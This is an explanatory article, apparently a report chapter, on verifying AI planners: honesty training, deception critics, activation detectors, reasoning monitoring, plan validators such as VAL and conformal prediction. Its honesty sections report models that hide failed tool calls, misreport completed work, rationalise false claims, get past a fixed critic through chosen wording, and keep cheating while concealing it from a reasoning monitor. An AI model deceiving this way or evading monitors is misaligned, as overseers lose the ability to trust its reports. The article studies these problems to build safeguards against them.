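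The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be. If the planner gets the bridge's closing time wrong, the truck may lose eight hours. Phoning the operator takes five minutes. If p is the probability that the planner's answer is right, the planner should rely on that answer only when (1 − p) × 480 minutes is less than 5 minutes, so p must be above about 99 percent. The penalty for a wrong answer should therefore be 95 points rather than 3.

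This scoring works only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. A planner that estimates a 90 percent chance of being right but is right only 60 percent of the time will keep answering and losing points, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents are still overconfident on some tasks. The evaluator must also know the right answer. If the evaluator never discovers the eight boxes left in the truck, the planner won't be penalized for its wrong answer.

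### Rewarding confessions

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the model's instructions and states whether it followed each one. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it changes the reward for the main answer. A planner that earned a high score by falsely claiming 40 deliveries can therefore admit to 32 without losing that score.

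The hope is that telling the truth is then the easiest way to earn the second reward. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. This figure is less reassuring if the model rarely misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in more than a fifth of those.

Training improved the honesty of confessions only modestly, because the model often confessed even without it. The training wasn't meant to make the main answers more honest, so it doesn't help an agency that reads only the main report. Li, Liu and colleagues add that a confession depends on the model detecting its own fault. A planner that left a box loaded without detecting the mistake would not confess to it.

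They also tested a related method, which trains a model to look for deception in its own reasoning. It stopped their three models from using the forbidden search tool. In another test, a model plays a professional with a hidden mistake or a bad motive, and a user asks about it. But there the largest model deceived in 74 percent of cases after this training, compared with 69 percent before any training.

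### Training a critic alongside the agent

The method that Li, Liu and colleagues propose gives the job of finding deception to a second model. It has four steps:

1. The agent does a task, and an evaluator scores the part of its work that a user would normally see.
2. A critic reads the complete record, including every tool call. It either points out a deceptive act, with a quotation and an explanation, or reports that it found none.
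3. A verifier checks that the quotation really appears in the record and that it supports the accusation.
4. The critic gains points for a correct accusation and loses them for a false accusation or a missed deception. The agent loses points for deception that the verifier confirms.

Both models keep learning, and the critic learns faster than the agent. The researchers prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent is honest and the critic is correct at every equilibrium, meaning a point where neither can gain by changing its behaviour. With a flawed verifier, the correct critique still scores highest if it should score at least c points more than any other and the verifier's average error on any case is less than c/2.

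The trained critic helped greatly. This table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, the largest agent in the study:

| Training | Deceived in role-playing | Answered questions correctly without the forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 69% | 33% |
| Reward for task success only | 31% | 0% |
| Fixed monitor | 80% | 35% |
| Fixed critic | 97% | 38% |
| Critic that keeps learning | 7% | 47% |

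The fixed critic did so badly because the agent found wording that got past it, and training reinforced that wording. KataGo's opponents exploited the same weakness. A critic that keeps learning can adapt, and even one with 3 billion parameters was enough to train the 8-billion-parameter agent.

There are good reasons to doubt that the method would work as well on a frontier planner. In two of the three test environments, deception mostly meant using a forbidden tool, which is easy to spot in a log. The proof covers the verifier's worst-case error, but the researchers measured its average error, which was only just below the limit for one of the verifier models they tried. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training a real language model will reach the honest equilibrium.

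The critic also can't expose what the record leaves out. If nothing in the truck records which boxes were unloaded, the critic has only the claim of 40 deliveries, like the dispatcher.

### Reading the model's internal state

A detector might catch a false report before the model writes it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, looked for early signs of deception in Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on tasks like those with the broken tools. They left the agent unchanged and trained a detector on its activations (the numbers the model computes as it writes) from 750 runs that ended honestly and 750 that ended in deception. The detector used only activations from the steps before the agent either admitted the failure or began to cover it up.

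Given a deceptive run and an honest one, the detector scored the deceptive run higher about 89 percent of the time. It did just as well without the last seven steps. It did no better than chance after the first step of a task, but was right about 80 percent of the time after ten steps.

The researchers then tried to make the runs flagged by the detector honest by shifting their activations in the direction that typically separated honest runs from deceptive ones. Across 500 test runs, the share of deceptive runs fell from 50 to 27 percent. The detector had flagged 216 of the deceptive runs, and 121 of these became honest. But it had also flagged 48 honest runs, and 13 of those became deceptive.

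Those 13 runs would matter much more where deception is rare. Suppose the agency's planner runs 1,000 times and would deceive in 50 of those runs. At the same rates, the detector would flag 43 of the 50, and the shift would make 24 of them honest. It would also flag 182 of the 950 honest runs and make about 49 of those deceptive. The number of deceptive runs would rise from 50 to about 74. At these rates, the shift helps only if the planner would otherwise deceive in more than about 9 percent of runs. A figure based on 13 cases is uncertain, but the agency would be safer using such a detector to choose which reports to check by hand.

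False alarms also limit that use. Zhang and colleagues trained similar detectors by replaying other models' runs through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Their detector for false claims caught 57 percent of the runs that contained one, at a setting that wrongly flagged 2 percent of neutral turns. Runs in their benchmark average 16 turns, so if the errors were independent, about 28 percent of honest runs of that length would be falsely flagged at least once. With the false-alarm rate lowered to 1 percent per turn, the detector caught only 19 percent of the false claims.

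It also isn't clear what such a detector measures. GLM-4.7-Flash had no part in the original decisions, so its activations can't reveal what the acting model believed. They may instead reflect something suspicious in the text. And if developers trained a model to satisfy a detector, the model could learn to deceive in ways the detector misses, as agents did with the fixed critic.

### Does honesty training carry over?

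The results for GPT-5 in the broken-tool tests suggest that honesty training can fail to carry over between situations that a person would consider almost the same. OpenAI had trained the model specifically against deception, and it never hid a failed download when the requested file didn't exist. But when the download tool was missing, it hid the failure 72.5 percent of the time.

General safety training did no better in the experiments with the forbidden search tool. When Li, Liu and colleagues added examples of helpful and safe behaviour to the training for correct answers, their models still used the tool on nearly every question.

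Claude Opus 5 also deceived more often when the temptation was subtle than when it was obvious. Given a single incentive to deceive, it deceived in 59 percent of one set of DecepEval tasks and refused in 24 percent. When Xu and colleagues added three more inducements, deception fell to 19 percent and refusals rose to 57 percent. Many of its responses contained safety warnings, which suggests that it had learned to resist blatant manipulation. A planner at the health agency is more likely to face a single incentive, such as a target for on-time deliveries.

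There is some evidence that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than training it on example cases. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, though the training was very different from the test. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

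These results show that honesty training can have wider effects, but they don't show that a planner trained this way would report a failed delivery. The agency can test that more directly by breaking a tool during a trial run and reading the planner's report to see whether it mentions the failure.

### Does written reasoning show the real reasons?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a supervisor could look there for the real reasons behind a plan. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this would work in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

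A model can use a hint that gives away the answer without writing anything about it, because the hint takes no working out. METR found later in 2025 that when a clue was too complicated to use without intermediate steps, the model's reasoning almost always showed that it had used the clue. This is encouraging for planning, because a planner probably can't schedule 84 actions without writing some of them down. It could still hide a simple preference for one route, though.

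The *Trilemma* study adds the difficulty that a model can acknowledge the truth in its reasoning and then rationalize a false claim. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false, but 18 of those then argued themselves out of the doubt. One agent first reasoned that calling Carol "strong" for a project would contradict the evidence, then decided that it was "not a lie". The other 21 agents had read the fact that contradicted their claim but never acknowledged the conflict. A monitor that looks for admissions would miss these 21, and one that relies on the conclusion an agent reaches in its reasoning would miss nearly all 41.

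Telling the agents never to lie didn't reduce false claims, which about 30 in 100 agents made with or without the instruction. The number that made them without any acknowledgement rose from 9 to 16, though with so few agents the increase may be due to chance. Taraz and colleagues suggest that the instruction led agents to skip over their doubts instead of acting on them.

OpenAI researchers had found a clearer case of this in 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it. According to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the company now monitors the model's complete runs in internal use, including its written reasoning. That monitoring will stay useful only if OpenAI doesn't also train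 the model to produce reasoning that looks innocent.

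## Checking plans against a formal description of the task

The health agency doesn't have to trust a planner's reasoning if it can check the plan. Where a formal description of the task exists, a language model can suggest a plan and an ordinary program can check whether the plan is valid. The result depends only on the plan and the description, so it is the same whether the model reasoned well, guessed or tried to deceive.

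Checking a plan is also much easier than finding one. A planner may have to search a large part of 9 × 10²⁷ arrangements of boxes, but a validator, a program that checks finished plans, only has to work through 84 actions. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020) noted in *Proof-Carrying Plans* that nobody had fully verified a mainstream planner, partly because planners are complicated programs built for speed. With a validator, the agency can use an unverified planner or a language model, which nobody could verify.

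### How a validator works

The standard validator for PDDL is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (2005), in *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, explain that they first built it for a planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. In outline, a validator works like this:

1. Check that every action and object in the plan exists in the description.
2. Start from the initial state.
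3. Take the next action and check its preconditions in the current state. If any of them is false, reject the plan.
4. Otherwise, remove the facts that the action makes false, add those it makes true, and update any numbers. Repeat from step 3 until no actions are left.
5. Accept the plan if the final state satisfies the goal.

VAL handles events such as the bridge closing by inserting special actions into the plan at the right times, according to King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*. One of these actions would make `(open bridge)` false at hour 14.

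Suppose a language model writes a plan for the vaccine delivery but forgets to unload the twentieth box at clinic A. The validator would go through it as follows:

| Actions | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1–20: load boxes 1 to 20 at the depot | 20 boxes in the truck, room for 0 more |
| 21: drive to clinic A | Truck at clinic A |
| 22–40: unload boxes 1 to 19 | 1 box in the truck, room for 19 more |
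| 41: drive to the depot | Truck at the depot |
| 42–60: load boxes 21 to 39 | 20 boxes in the truck, room for 0 more |
| 61: load box 40 | Not applicable |

Loading requires room for at least one more box, so the validator rejects the plan. In simplified form, its message is:

```
Plan failed at action 61: (load box40 truck depot)
Unsatisfied condition: (>= (room truck) 1)
Current value: (room truck) = 0
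```

The message identifies the action that failed, but the mistake came 20 actions earlier, when the truck left clinic A with box 20 still aboard. If the plan had also left box 40 at the depot, every action would have been applicable, and only the goal test would have exposed the error.

Howey and colleagues extended VAL to give advice on repairing a rejected plan. VAL identifies which parts of a precondition are false. If the precondition requires several facts at once, the advice lists all the missing ones, and if any of several facts would do, it lists the alternatives. The advice doesn't cover which actions would make those facts true or what else those actions might disturb.

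VAL and the software around it were tested on plans for Beagle 2, a Mars lander that was lost in 2003. One plan used the lander's microscope on a rock without first focusing it or moving the arm into place. VAL detected both faults, and the surrounding software proposed an action to fix each. The focusing action also had an unmet precondition, but the software was designed to leave that for the next round so that a human planner could accept, reject or change each repair.

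VAL comes with no warranty, and a bug could cause it to accept an invalid plan. The agency can reduce this risk by also running an independently written validator.

### The LLM-Modulo framework

A rejected plan is more useful if the model can learn what was wrong with it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a framework called LLM-Modulo that puts a language model and a set of checking programs, or "critics", in a loop:

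1. The language model reads the task and suggests a plan.
2. The critics check it. "Hard" critics test whether the plan is correct, for example by running VAL or adding up its cost. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models.
3. If every hard critic approves, the system can return the plan.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

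The feedback can be a bare "try again", a single fault, or a full list of faults. The controller can also prompt for a different kind of plan, so that the model doesn't keep generating variations of one that failed.

People supply the description that the critics use. A language model may draft the list of actions, preconditions and effects, but an expert checks it once for each domain. The user then fills in whatever the request left out for each task. At the health agency, a transport manager would confirm what loading and driving involve, and a dispatcher would confirm how many boxes each clinic needs.

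Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop itself because prompting the model round after round would take too much time, and because someone who knows the right answer may unknowingly steer the model towards it. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unconscious cues.

With VAL as the critic, the framework solved 82 percent of Blocks World tasks within 15 rounds of feedback and 70 percent of delivery tasks. It solved only about 10 percent of Blocks World tasks when the names were disguised. On a travel-planning benchmark, the best earlier method had solved 0.7 percent of tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The framework did about six times as well as the baselines, which suggests that it still failed most tasks.

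VAL ensured that every plan the framework accepted was valid, even with disguised names. But the framework can solve a task only if the model eventually suggests a valid plan. GPT-4 solved about a third of Blocks World tasks in a single attempt. If each of 15 attempts had an independent one-in-three chance of success, the framework would solve more than 99 percent of tasks. It solved 82 percent, which suggests that the model kept failing on some tasks despite the feedback.

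### Which of the claims still hold?

The paper's full title includes the claim that language models "can't plan". That was reasonable when only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans worked, but tests by Corrêa and colleagues showed that it is now out of date. GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps. Classical planners still have some advantages. They solved up to 34 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, compared with 16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and typically need only seconds on a single processor core.

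Kambhampati and colleagues also claimed that models can't improve their plans by criticising them, but *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports a counterexample. With no outside checker, self-criticism raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on small Blocks World tasks from 49.8 to 89.3 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68 to 89.5 percent. It didn't help a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, on the same puzzle, and a critic made no difference in the step-by-step tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues. So self-criticism can improve plans, but only for some models and tasks.

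The argument is still right about one thing, that only the outside check guarantees a plan is valid. A success rate of 89.3 percent means that about one plan in nine is wrong, and the agency can't tell from the rate which plans those are. Even Corrêa and colleagues, who argue that models can now plan, ran VAL on every plan and discarded the invalid ones. A better model makes the loop faster and more likely to succeed, but it doesn't make a plan that passes the check any more valid.

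A validator is worth having even when models rarely fail. If a planner is right 98 percent of the time, the agency unknowingly sends out two bad plans in every 100. With a validator and a correct description of the task, the agency learns that two deliveries have no plan yet, and a dispatcher can plan them by hand.

### Checking a plan before the model has finished

LLM-Modulo checks only complete plans, but a reasoning model may find a valid plan along the way and then abandon it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, developed a way to check plans while the model is still reasoning. Their program pauses the model at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. The model then writes out the plan implied by its reasoning so far, and VAL checks it. There are four possible responses:

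- If the plan is valid, the program stops the model and returns that plan.
- If every action is applicable but the plan doesn't yet reach the goal, the model continues.
- If an action isn't applicable, the program adds VAL's explanation to the model's reasoning.
- If the same kind of error appears at three checks in a row, the program tells the model to rethink its whole approach.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 500 tasks in five domains, using three sizes of an open model based on DeepSeek-R1. "Repair afterwards" in the table means checking only finished plans, with up to three rounds.

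| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Repair afterwards | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| Checking during reasoning | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Both | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |
| Classical planner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the middle-sized model, checking during reasoning was no better than repairing finished plans, and for the largest it was only slightly better. Using both worked best and took fewer tokens than repair alone. In one domain, which involves scheduling a lift, 84 percent of the largest model's failures were cases where it had found a valid plan and then replaced it.

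The program doesn't always extract the plan faithfully. In a sample of 128 checks, the extracted plan matched the researchers' reading of the reasoning 87.5 percent of the time. A mismatch can waste time or send the model misleading feedback, but it can't make the program accept an invalid plan, because VAL checks the same list of actions that the program returns.

The classical planner solved every task, so an agency with a complete formal description has little reason to use a language model for tasks like these. The method is more useful where a validator exists but a ready-made planner doesn't. In one such setting, a simulated household, the middle-sized model's success rate rose from 20 to 59 percent with the method, and to 69 percent with repair added.

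### Translating the task for a classical planner

A language model can instead translate the request into a formal description, from which a classical planner finds the plan. If the bridge is shut for the whole 48 hours, a complete planner can prove that no plan exists, whereas LLM-Modulo can only give up after a set number of rounds. *Reliable and Generalizable Real-World Planning with LLM-based Formalized Programming* (Hao, 2025) describes a related system in which a language model expresses the task as constraints and a solver identifies which requirements can't all be met. The system could, for example, show the dispatcher that the delivery to clinic C conflicts with the bridge closure and suggest a later deadline.

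Kambhampati and colleagues consider translation too limited a role for a language model, because it restricts tasks to those the planner can express and search. A model that suggests plans can draw on broader knowledge, and separate critics, each using its own format, can check cost, timing and preferences.

The greater risk is a wrong translation. If the model writes that clinic C needs six boxes instead of eight, the planner will return a valid plan for the wrong delivery. Tests of LLMFP showed that misleading names can also corrupt the translation.

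Models are good at translating a task's goals when they don't have to translate the rest of the task. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate informal requests from video game testers into PDDL. All six were right more than 92 percent of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96 percent.

Translating the objects and starting facts as well is harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites results in which more than 96 percent of descriptions were grammatically correct PDDL, but only 25 to 34 percent had the right meaning. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) studied this gap by giving a model the correct list of actions and one worked example, and having it write the rest. They accepted a description if it was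 grammatical, a planner found a valid plan for it, and a language model judged that it matched the request. They then compared it with a reference description that the model hadn't seen.

| Tasks | Accepted | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Simple puzzles (Planetarium benchmark) | 58% | 42% |
| Simple puzzles (AutoPlanBench) | 75% | 71% |
| Deliveries and satellites (AutoPlanBench) | 48% | 65% |
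| Tasks with times or numbers | 73% | 7% |

The vaccine delivery has both times and numbers, so the last row is the most relevant. Fewer than 93 percent of those descriptions may have been wrong, because the comparison was strict and a description can differ from the reference and still be right. The main results come from an older, small model, GPT-4.1 mini, though GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern.

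The researchers read 24 descriptions themselves, which gives better evidence of whether a description matches the request. The language model that judged the descriptions agreed with them on only 13. It accepted 12, three of which didn't match the request, and rejected eight that did. Sending rejected descriptions back for repair could also make the results worse. On the delivery and satellite tasks, without a worked example, the share of descriptions that matched the reference fell from 67 to 57 percent after repair.

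Writing the actions is harder still, because one missing precondition affects every task in the domain. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this and reports tests in ten domains. A language model writes each action from a short description, other programs check its grammar and consistency, and classical planners try the result on a practice problem. With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the language model, the planners then found plans for 95 percent of test problems, compared with 53 percent when the model wrote the actions in a single pass. With GPT-5-mini, the rates were 93 and 71 percent. In the hardest domain, which is about mixing drinks, the system reached only 47 percent with DeepSeek-v4-flash and 33 percent with GPT-5-mini.

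These rates don't measure how many plans would work, because the planners used the descriptions the models had written. A missing precondition can raise the rate. If a model left out the bridge's opening hours, a planner would find a plan more easily, but the plan might cross the bridge while it was closed. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the actions with the correct ones. The models had recovered 98 to 99 percent of the preconditions and 97 percent of the effects. Even at 98 percent, a domain with 50 preconditions would be missing one on average. The comparison also didn't count incorrect conditions the models had added.

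An agency can avoid much of this risk by having an engineer write a formal description of the actions once. Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, did this for a four-legged robot with an arm. A classical planner handled the parts of each task it could express, a language model handled the rest, and the engineer's rules blocked any inapplicable action the model suggested. The robot completed all ten test tasks, compared with five for a language model alone and three for a classical planner alone. Ten tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but the classical planner's low score shows why people want a language model in the system. Some of the tasks involved ambiguous requests from people, which are hard to describe in advance.

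### A valid plan that spoils the vaccine

An early proposal for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want, used the same division of labour. A language model would describe the world in a planning language, and a classical planner would choose every action, subject to a formal rule against harming people. The proposer hoped this rule would be more dependable than training a model whose workings nobody understands. One respondent asked what would make this safer, and doubted that anyone could strictly formalise "not harming humans".

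If a validator works correctly and accepts a plan, the plan is valid according to the formal description of the task, D, but the validator doesn't check whether D matches the world. The plan will work in the real world if D states the right goal and starting facts and, at every step, correctly predicts whether the action is possible and how it affects anything the goal depends on. D doesn't have to be right about actions that the plan never uses.

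Suppose the agency's description includes the bridge, the deadline, the truck's limit and a rule that vaccine stays cold as long as the truck's cooling unit is on, but not how long the doors are open. The depot has a chilled loading bay, but the clinics don't. On a hot day, the boxes in the truck start at 4 degrees and warm by a quarter of a degree for every minute that the doors are open. They spoil above 8 degrees, so they last 16 minutes with the doors open. Each box takes two minutes to unload and goes straight into the clinic's refrigerator.

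The correct 84-action plan passes every check, and the validator is right to accept it, but the plan ruins 24 of the 40 boxes. The truck crosses the bridge on time with its cooling unit on. At clinic A, unloading takes 40 minutes, and only the first eight boxes are out within 16 minutes, so the other 12 spoil. On the second trip, unloading at clinic B takes 24 minutes, so four of its 12 boxes spoil, along with all eight still in the truck for clinic C.

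The agency can add the missing fact. VAL can check quantities that change continuously, so the action for unloading could include:

```
:condition (over all (<= (temperature ?t) 8))
:effect    (increase (temperature ?t) (* #t 0.25))
```

These lines require the temperature to stay at or below 8 degrees throughout the action, and specify that it rises by a quarter of a degree per minute. VAL would now reject the plan at the ninth box. A better plan would unload eight boxes, shut the doors until the truck has cooled, and then continue.

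An omission like this does more harm when a planner searches for the best plan. Suppose the original description had included an action for shutting the doors, but no effect of leaving them open. A planner asked for the fastest delivery would never shut them, because doing so would take time and, according to the description, achieve nothing. A human driver might have shut them out of habit. Under heavy search, the validator therefore has the same weakness as any other evaluator that fails to check something that matters.

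### Finding the errors that a validator misses

Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover mistakes in translating the real task into a description, omissions from the description, or failures in carrying out the plan. The agency needs a different method to find each.

A translation error is a difference between what someone asked for and what the description contains, such as six boxes instead of eight. To help find these errors, an ordinary program can turn the formal goal back into text such as "Clinic C: 6 boxes" for the dispatcher to compare with the request. A fixed template is safer for this than a summary from the language model, because the model might repeat the request instead of reporting what the description contains. The agency can also have two different models translate the request and check each model's plan against the other's description. If a plan satisfies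 one description but not the other, at least one translation is probably wrong.

Asking the user questions can prevent such errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites results for linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. In those results, accuracy was 86 percent when the system could ask what an ambiguous request meant and 44 percent when it couldn't.

Checking a plan doesn't work if the model being checked controls what the checker is given. *Grading the Graders* (2026) found that every verification failure it catalogued came from the checker's input rather than the checker itself. In one case, a checker got all 42 of its test cases right, but the language model it was meant to check then gave it the wrong problems to solve.

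An omission is harder to find because the missing fact may not be in the request either. The request didn't limit how long the doors stay open, so even a perfect translation of it would omit that limit. The agency can look for omissions by comparing the description with past deliveries. Lin, Grastien and Bercher, in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, developed a program that takes a plan known to work but ruled out by the description, and looks for changes to the description that would make the plan valid.

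Successful deliveries can show that a description is too strict, but they can't reveal the missing door rule, because its absence makes the description too permissive. The description would accept every successful delivery with or without the rule. The agency needs records of failures. If vaccine spoiled last July on a delivery that the description counts as valid, the description is missing something. Before there are any failures, the agency can ask an experienced driver to criticise some plans that have passed, or do a trial run with a thermometer in each empty box.

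An execution error occurs when the description is right but something goes differently in practice, such as a driver miscounting or a tyre bursting. No check made before departure can find such an error, but a validator works out the expected state after every action, and the agency can use those states as a checklist. After action 21, the truck should be at clinic A with 20 boxes aboard. If the driver finds 19, the agency should ask for a new plan from the actual state, because the validator approved the old plan on the assumption that there would be 20.

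Planning agents don't reliably do this on their own. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the best set-up solved 78 percent of solvable tasks when the model wrote a complete plan in advance, but no set-up solved more than 40 percent when agents acted step by step. The agents could have read the whole task, written a complete plan and then carried it out, so acting step by step didn't have to make their results worse. The agency should require a complete plan that passes the validator before the truck leaves, then compare the expected and actual states along the way.

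That comparison can also reveal an omission, but only if someone measures the omitted quantity. A driver who only counts boxes will find all 20 at clinic A, even though 12 are spoiled.

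## Guarantees about plans in the open world

A validator can check a plan only against a written description of the task, and no description can cover everything that might happen to a truck full of vaccine. Researchers have proposed three substitutes for a complete description: records of similar past cases, a model of the world that includes its own uncertainty, and an AI system that estimates how likely each action is to cause harm. They differ most in the assumptions their guarantees require.

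| Basis | What it offers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | The planner, with human help, chooses correctly in at least a set share of cases | New cases resemble the old ones, and the people who help are right |
| A model with stated uncertainty | A proven limit on the plan's risk | The world behaves in one of the ways the model allows |
| Cautious prediction | No action goes ahead if its estimated risk is too high | The estimates are good, even for unfamiliar actions |

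### Asking for help when more than one step looks right

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of answers instead of one, and makes the set large enough to contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to build KnowNo, which decides when a robot should ask a person what to do next:

1. A language model suggests four possible next steps, labelled A to D. KnowNo adds option E, "an option not listed here".
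2. The model gives each option a probability of being right.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses, or stops the robot if the right step isn't among the options.

The threshold comes from past cases in which people marked the right step. Suppose the health agency has 19 such cases and wants to keep the right step 90 percent of the time. It looks up the probability the model gave to the right step in each case. The lowest two are 8 and 22 percent. The threshold is the second lowest, 22 percent.

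One evening the truck gets back to the depot at 9, an hour before the bridge closes.

| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Load and cross the bridge tonight | 51% | Yes |
| B. Load in the morning and cross after 6 | 34% | Yes |
| C. Go back to clinic A | 8% | No |
| D. Refuel first | 5% | No |
| E. An option not listed here | 2% | No |

Two options remain, so the planner refers the decision to the dispatcher. If the model had given option A 85 percent, no other option could have reached 22 percent, and the truck would have left without anyone's approval.

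If the new case is just like the old ones, the probability assigned to its right step is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The threshold excludes the right step only if its probability ranks lowest or second lowest, which happens 2 times in 20. In general, with N past cases and an allowed error rate ε, the agency subtracts each right step's probability from 1, sorts the results from smallest to largest and takes the value q at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. KnowNo then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

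The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, its plans still met the 85 percent target on kitchen tasks. But it needed help in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for a better model.

The 90 percent is an average over all the sets of past cases the agency might have collected. About one in every 100 sets of 19 cases would give a true rate below 70 percent. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and set a stricter threshold to be 99 percent sure of reaching their target. Labeling the cases took about four hours for tasks with several steps. The agency would need at least 999 cases for a target of 99.9 percent, and with fewer the planner would have to ask about every step.

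Long plans need a different calculation because a planner that kept the right option 90 percent of the time at each of 84 independent steps would keep it at all 84 in only about one of every 7,000 plans. Ren and colleagues therefore scored each past plan by the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step, and set the threshold from those scores. If the step with the lowest probability meets the threshold, all the other steps do too. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later method for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, also scores each mission by its worst step.

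A lower threshold lets more wrong options through, so the system asks more questions. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. The robot completed 74 percent of the tasks, against a target of 75 percent and 38 percent without help, but it needed help at 58 percent of steps and at least once in 92 percent of trials. A current model would probably ask less often.

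The guarantee also covers only the choice of step. In the kitchen, 87 percent of plans were right but only 76 percent of tasks succeeded, because a robot can choose the right action and fail to carry it out. The guarantee also depends on the person giving the right answer. A dispatcher who hasn't heard about the bridge's new hours will confidently give the wrong one, option A.

### When new cases differ from old ones

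If all 19 cases date from summer, the threshold may be wrong in January. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured this effect in 16 open models with multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. They set the threshold on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. Each model's answer sets should have contained the right answer 90 percent of the time. Every model fell well below that on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half.

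The remedy gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. One program turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and another estimates how typical each old question is of the new subject. Suppose the agency has 100 past deliveries, 20 of them in winter, and the method gives the winter deliveries equal weight and the others none. The January threshold is then based on 20 cases. Five winter deliveries would be too few for a 90 percent target, so the planner would keep every option and ask the dispatcher every time, which is safe but makes the planner useless.

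Weighting raised the typical success rate for every model, helped most where the shortfall was worst, and made the sets only slightly larger. It didn't remove the shortfall entirely. Lin and colleagues prove that the set contains the right answer with probability at least

1 − α − Σ E[π_i d_i],

where α is the allowed error rate, π_i is the share of the weight on past case i, and d_i measures how much the statistics would change if that case's score and the new one's swapped places. The agency can't calculate d_i without knowing the right answers to the new cases. The formula explains when weighting will work, but it doesn't give the dispatcher a number to rely on.

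A safety margin can restore a definite guarantee if the size of the change has a known upper limit. Suppose that on nine summer trips in ten, the planner's forecast of when the truck would reach the bridge was wrong by at most 20 minutes. If winter adds no more than 15 minutes to any error, a margin of 35 minutes is enough for nine winter trips in ten. The guarantee fails if winter adds more than that, such as 40 minutes.

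In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tested such margins on a simulated vehicle that had to pass two moving obstacles in a corridor. They trained a model to generate typical forecasting errors for different conditions. The vehicle recognised the conditions from how fast the obstacles moved sideways. A vehicle that planned its whole route at the start often broke the safety rule when it used thresholds from the original conditions. With the margin, forecasts met the 90 percent target in all ten changed environments, including five that the model had not trained on.

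But Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of a change without some prior information, so they estimate it from a few recordings made in the new conditions or similar ones. They leave the case in which other road users react to the vehicle for later work. An attacker poses a harder problem, because someone who writes a hostile weather page will look for the case that the planner gets wrong.

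### World models, specifications and verifiers

A model of the world can cover situations that have never happened, which records can't. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, brought together several proposals that rely on one. A "guaranteed safe" system in their sense comes with a numerical safety guarantee, which depends on three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
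- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it won't.

A PDDL description and a validator are a simple case. The larger proposal adds two kinds of uncertainty. Sometimes people know the odds, for example that the cooling unit fails on one trip in 500. Sometimes they know only what could happen, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The world model is then a set of possible models, M, and the verifier has to show that for every model m in the set,

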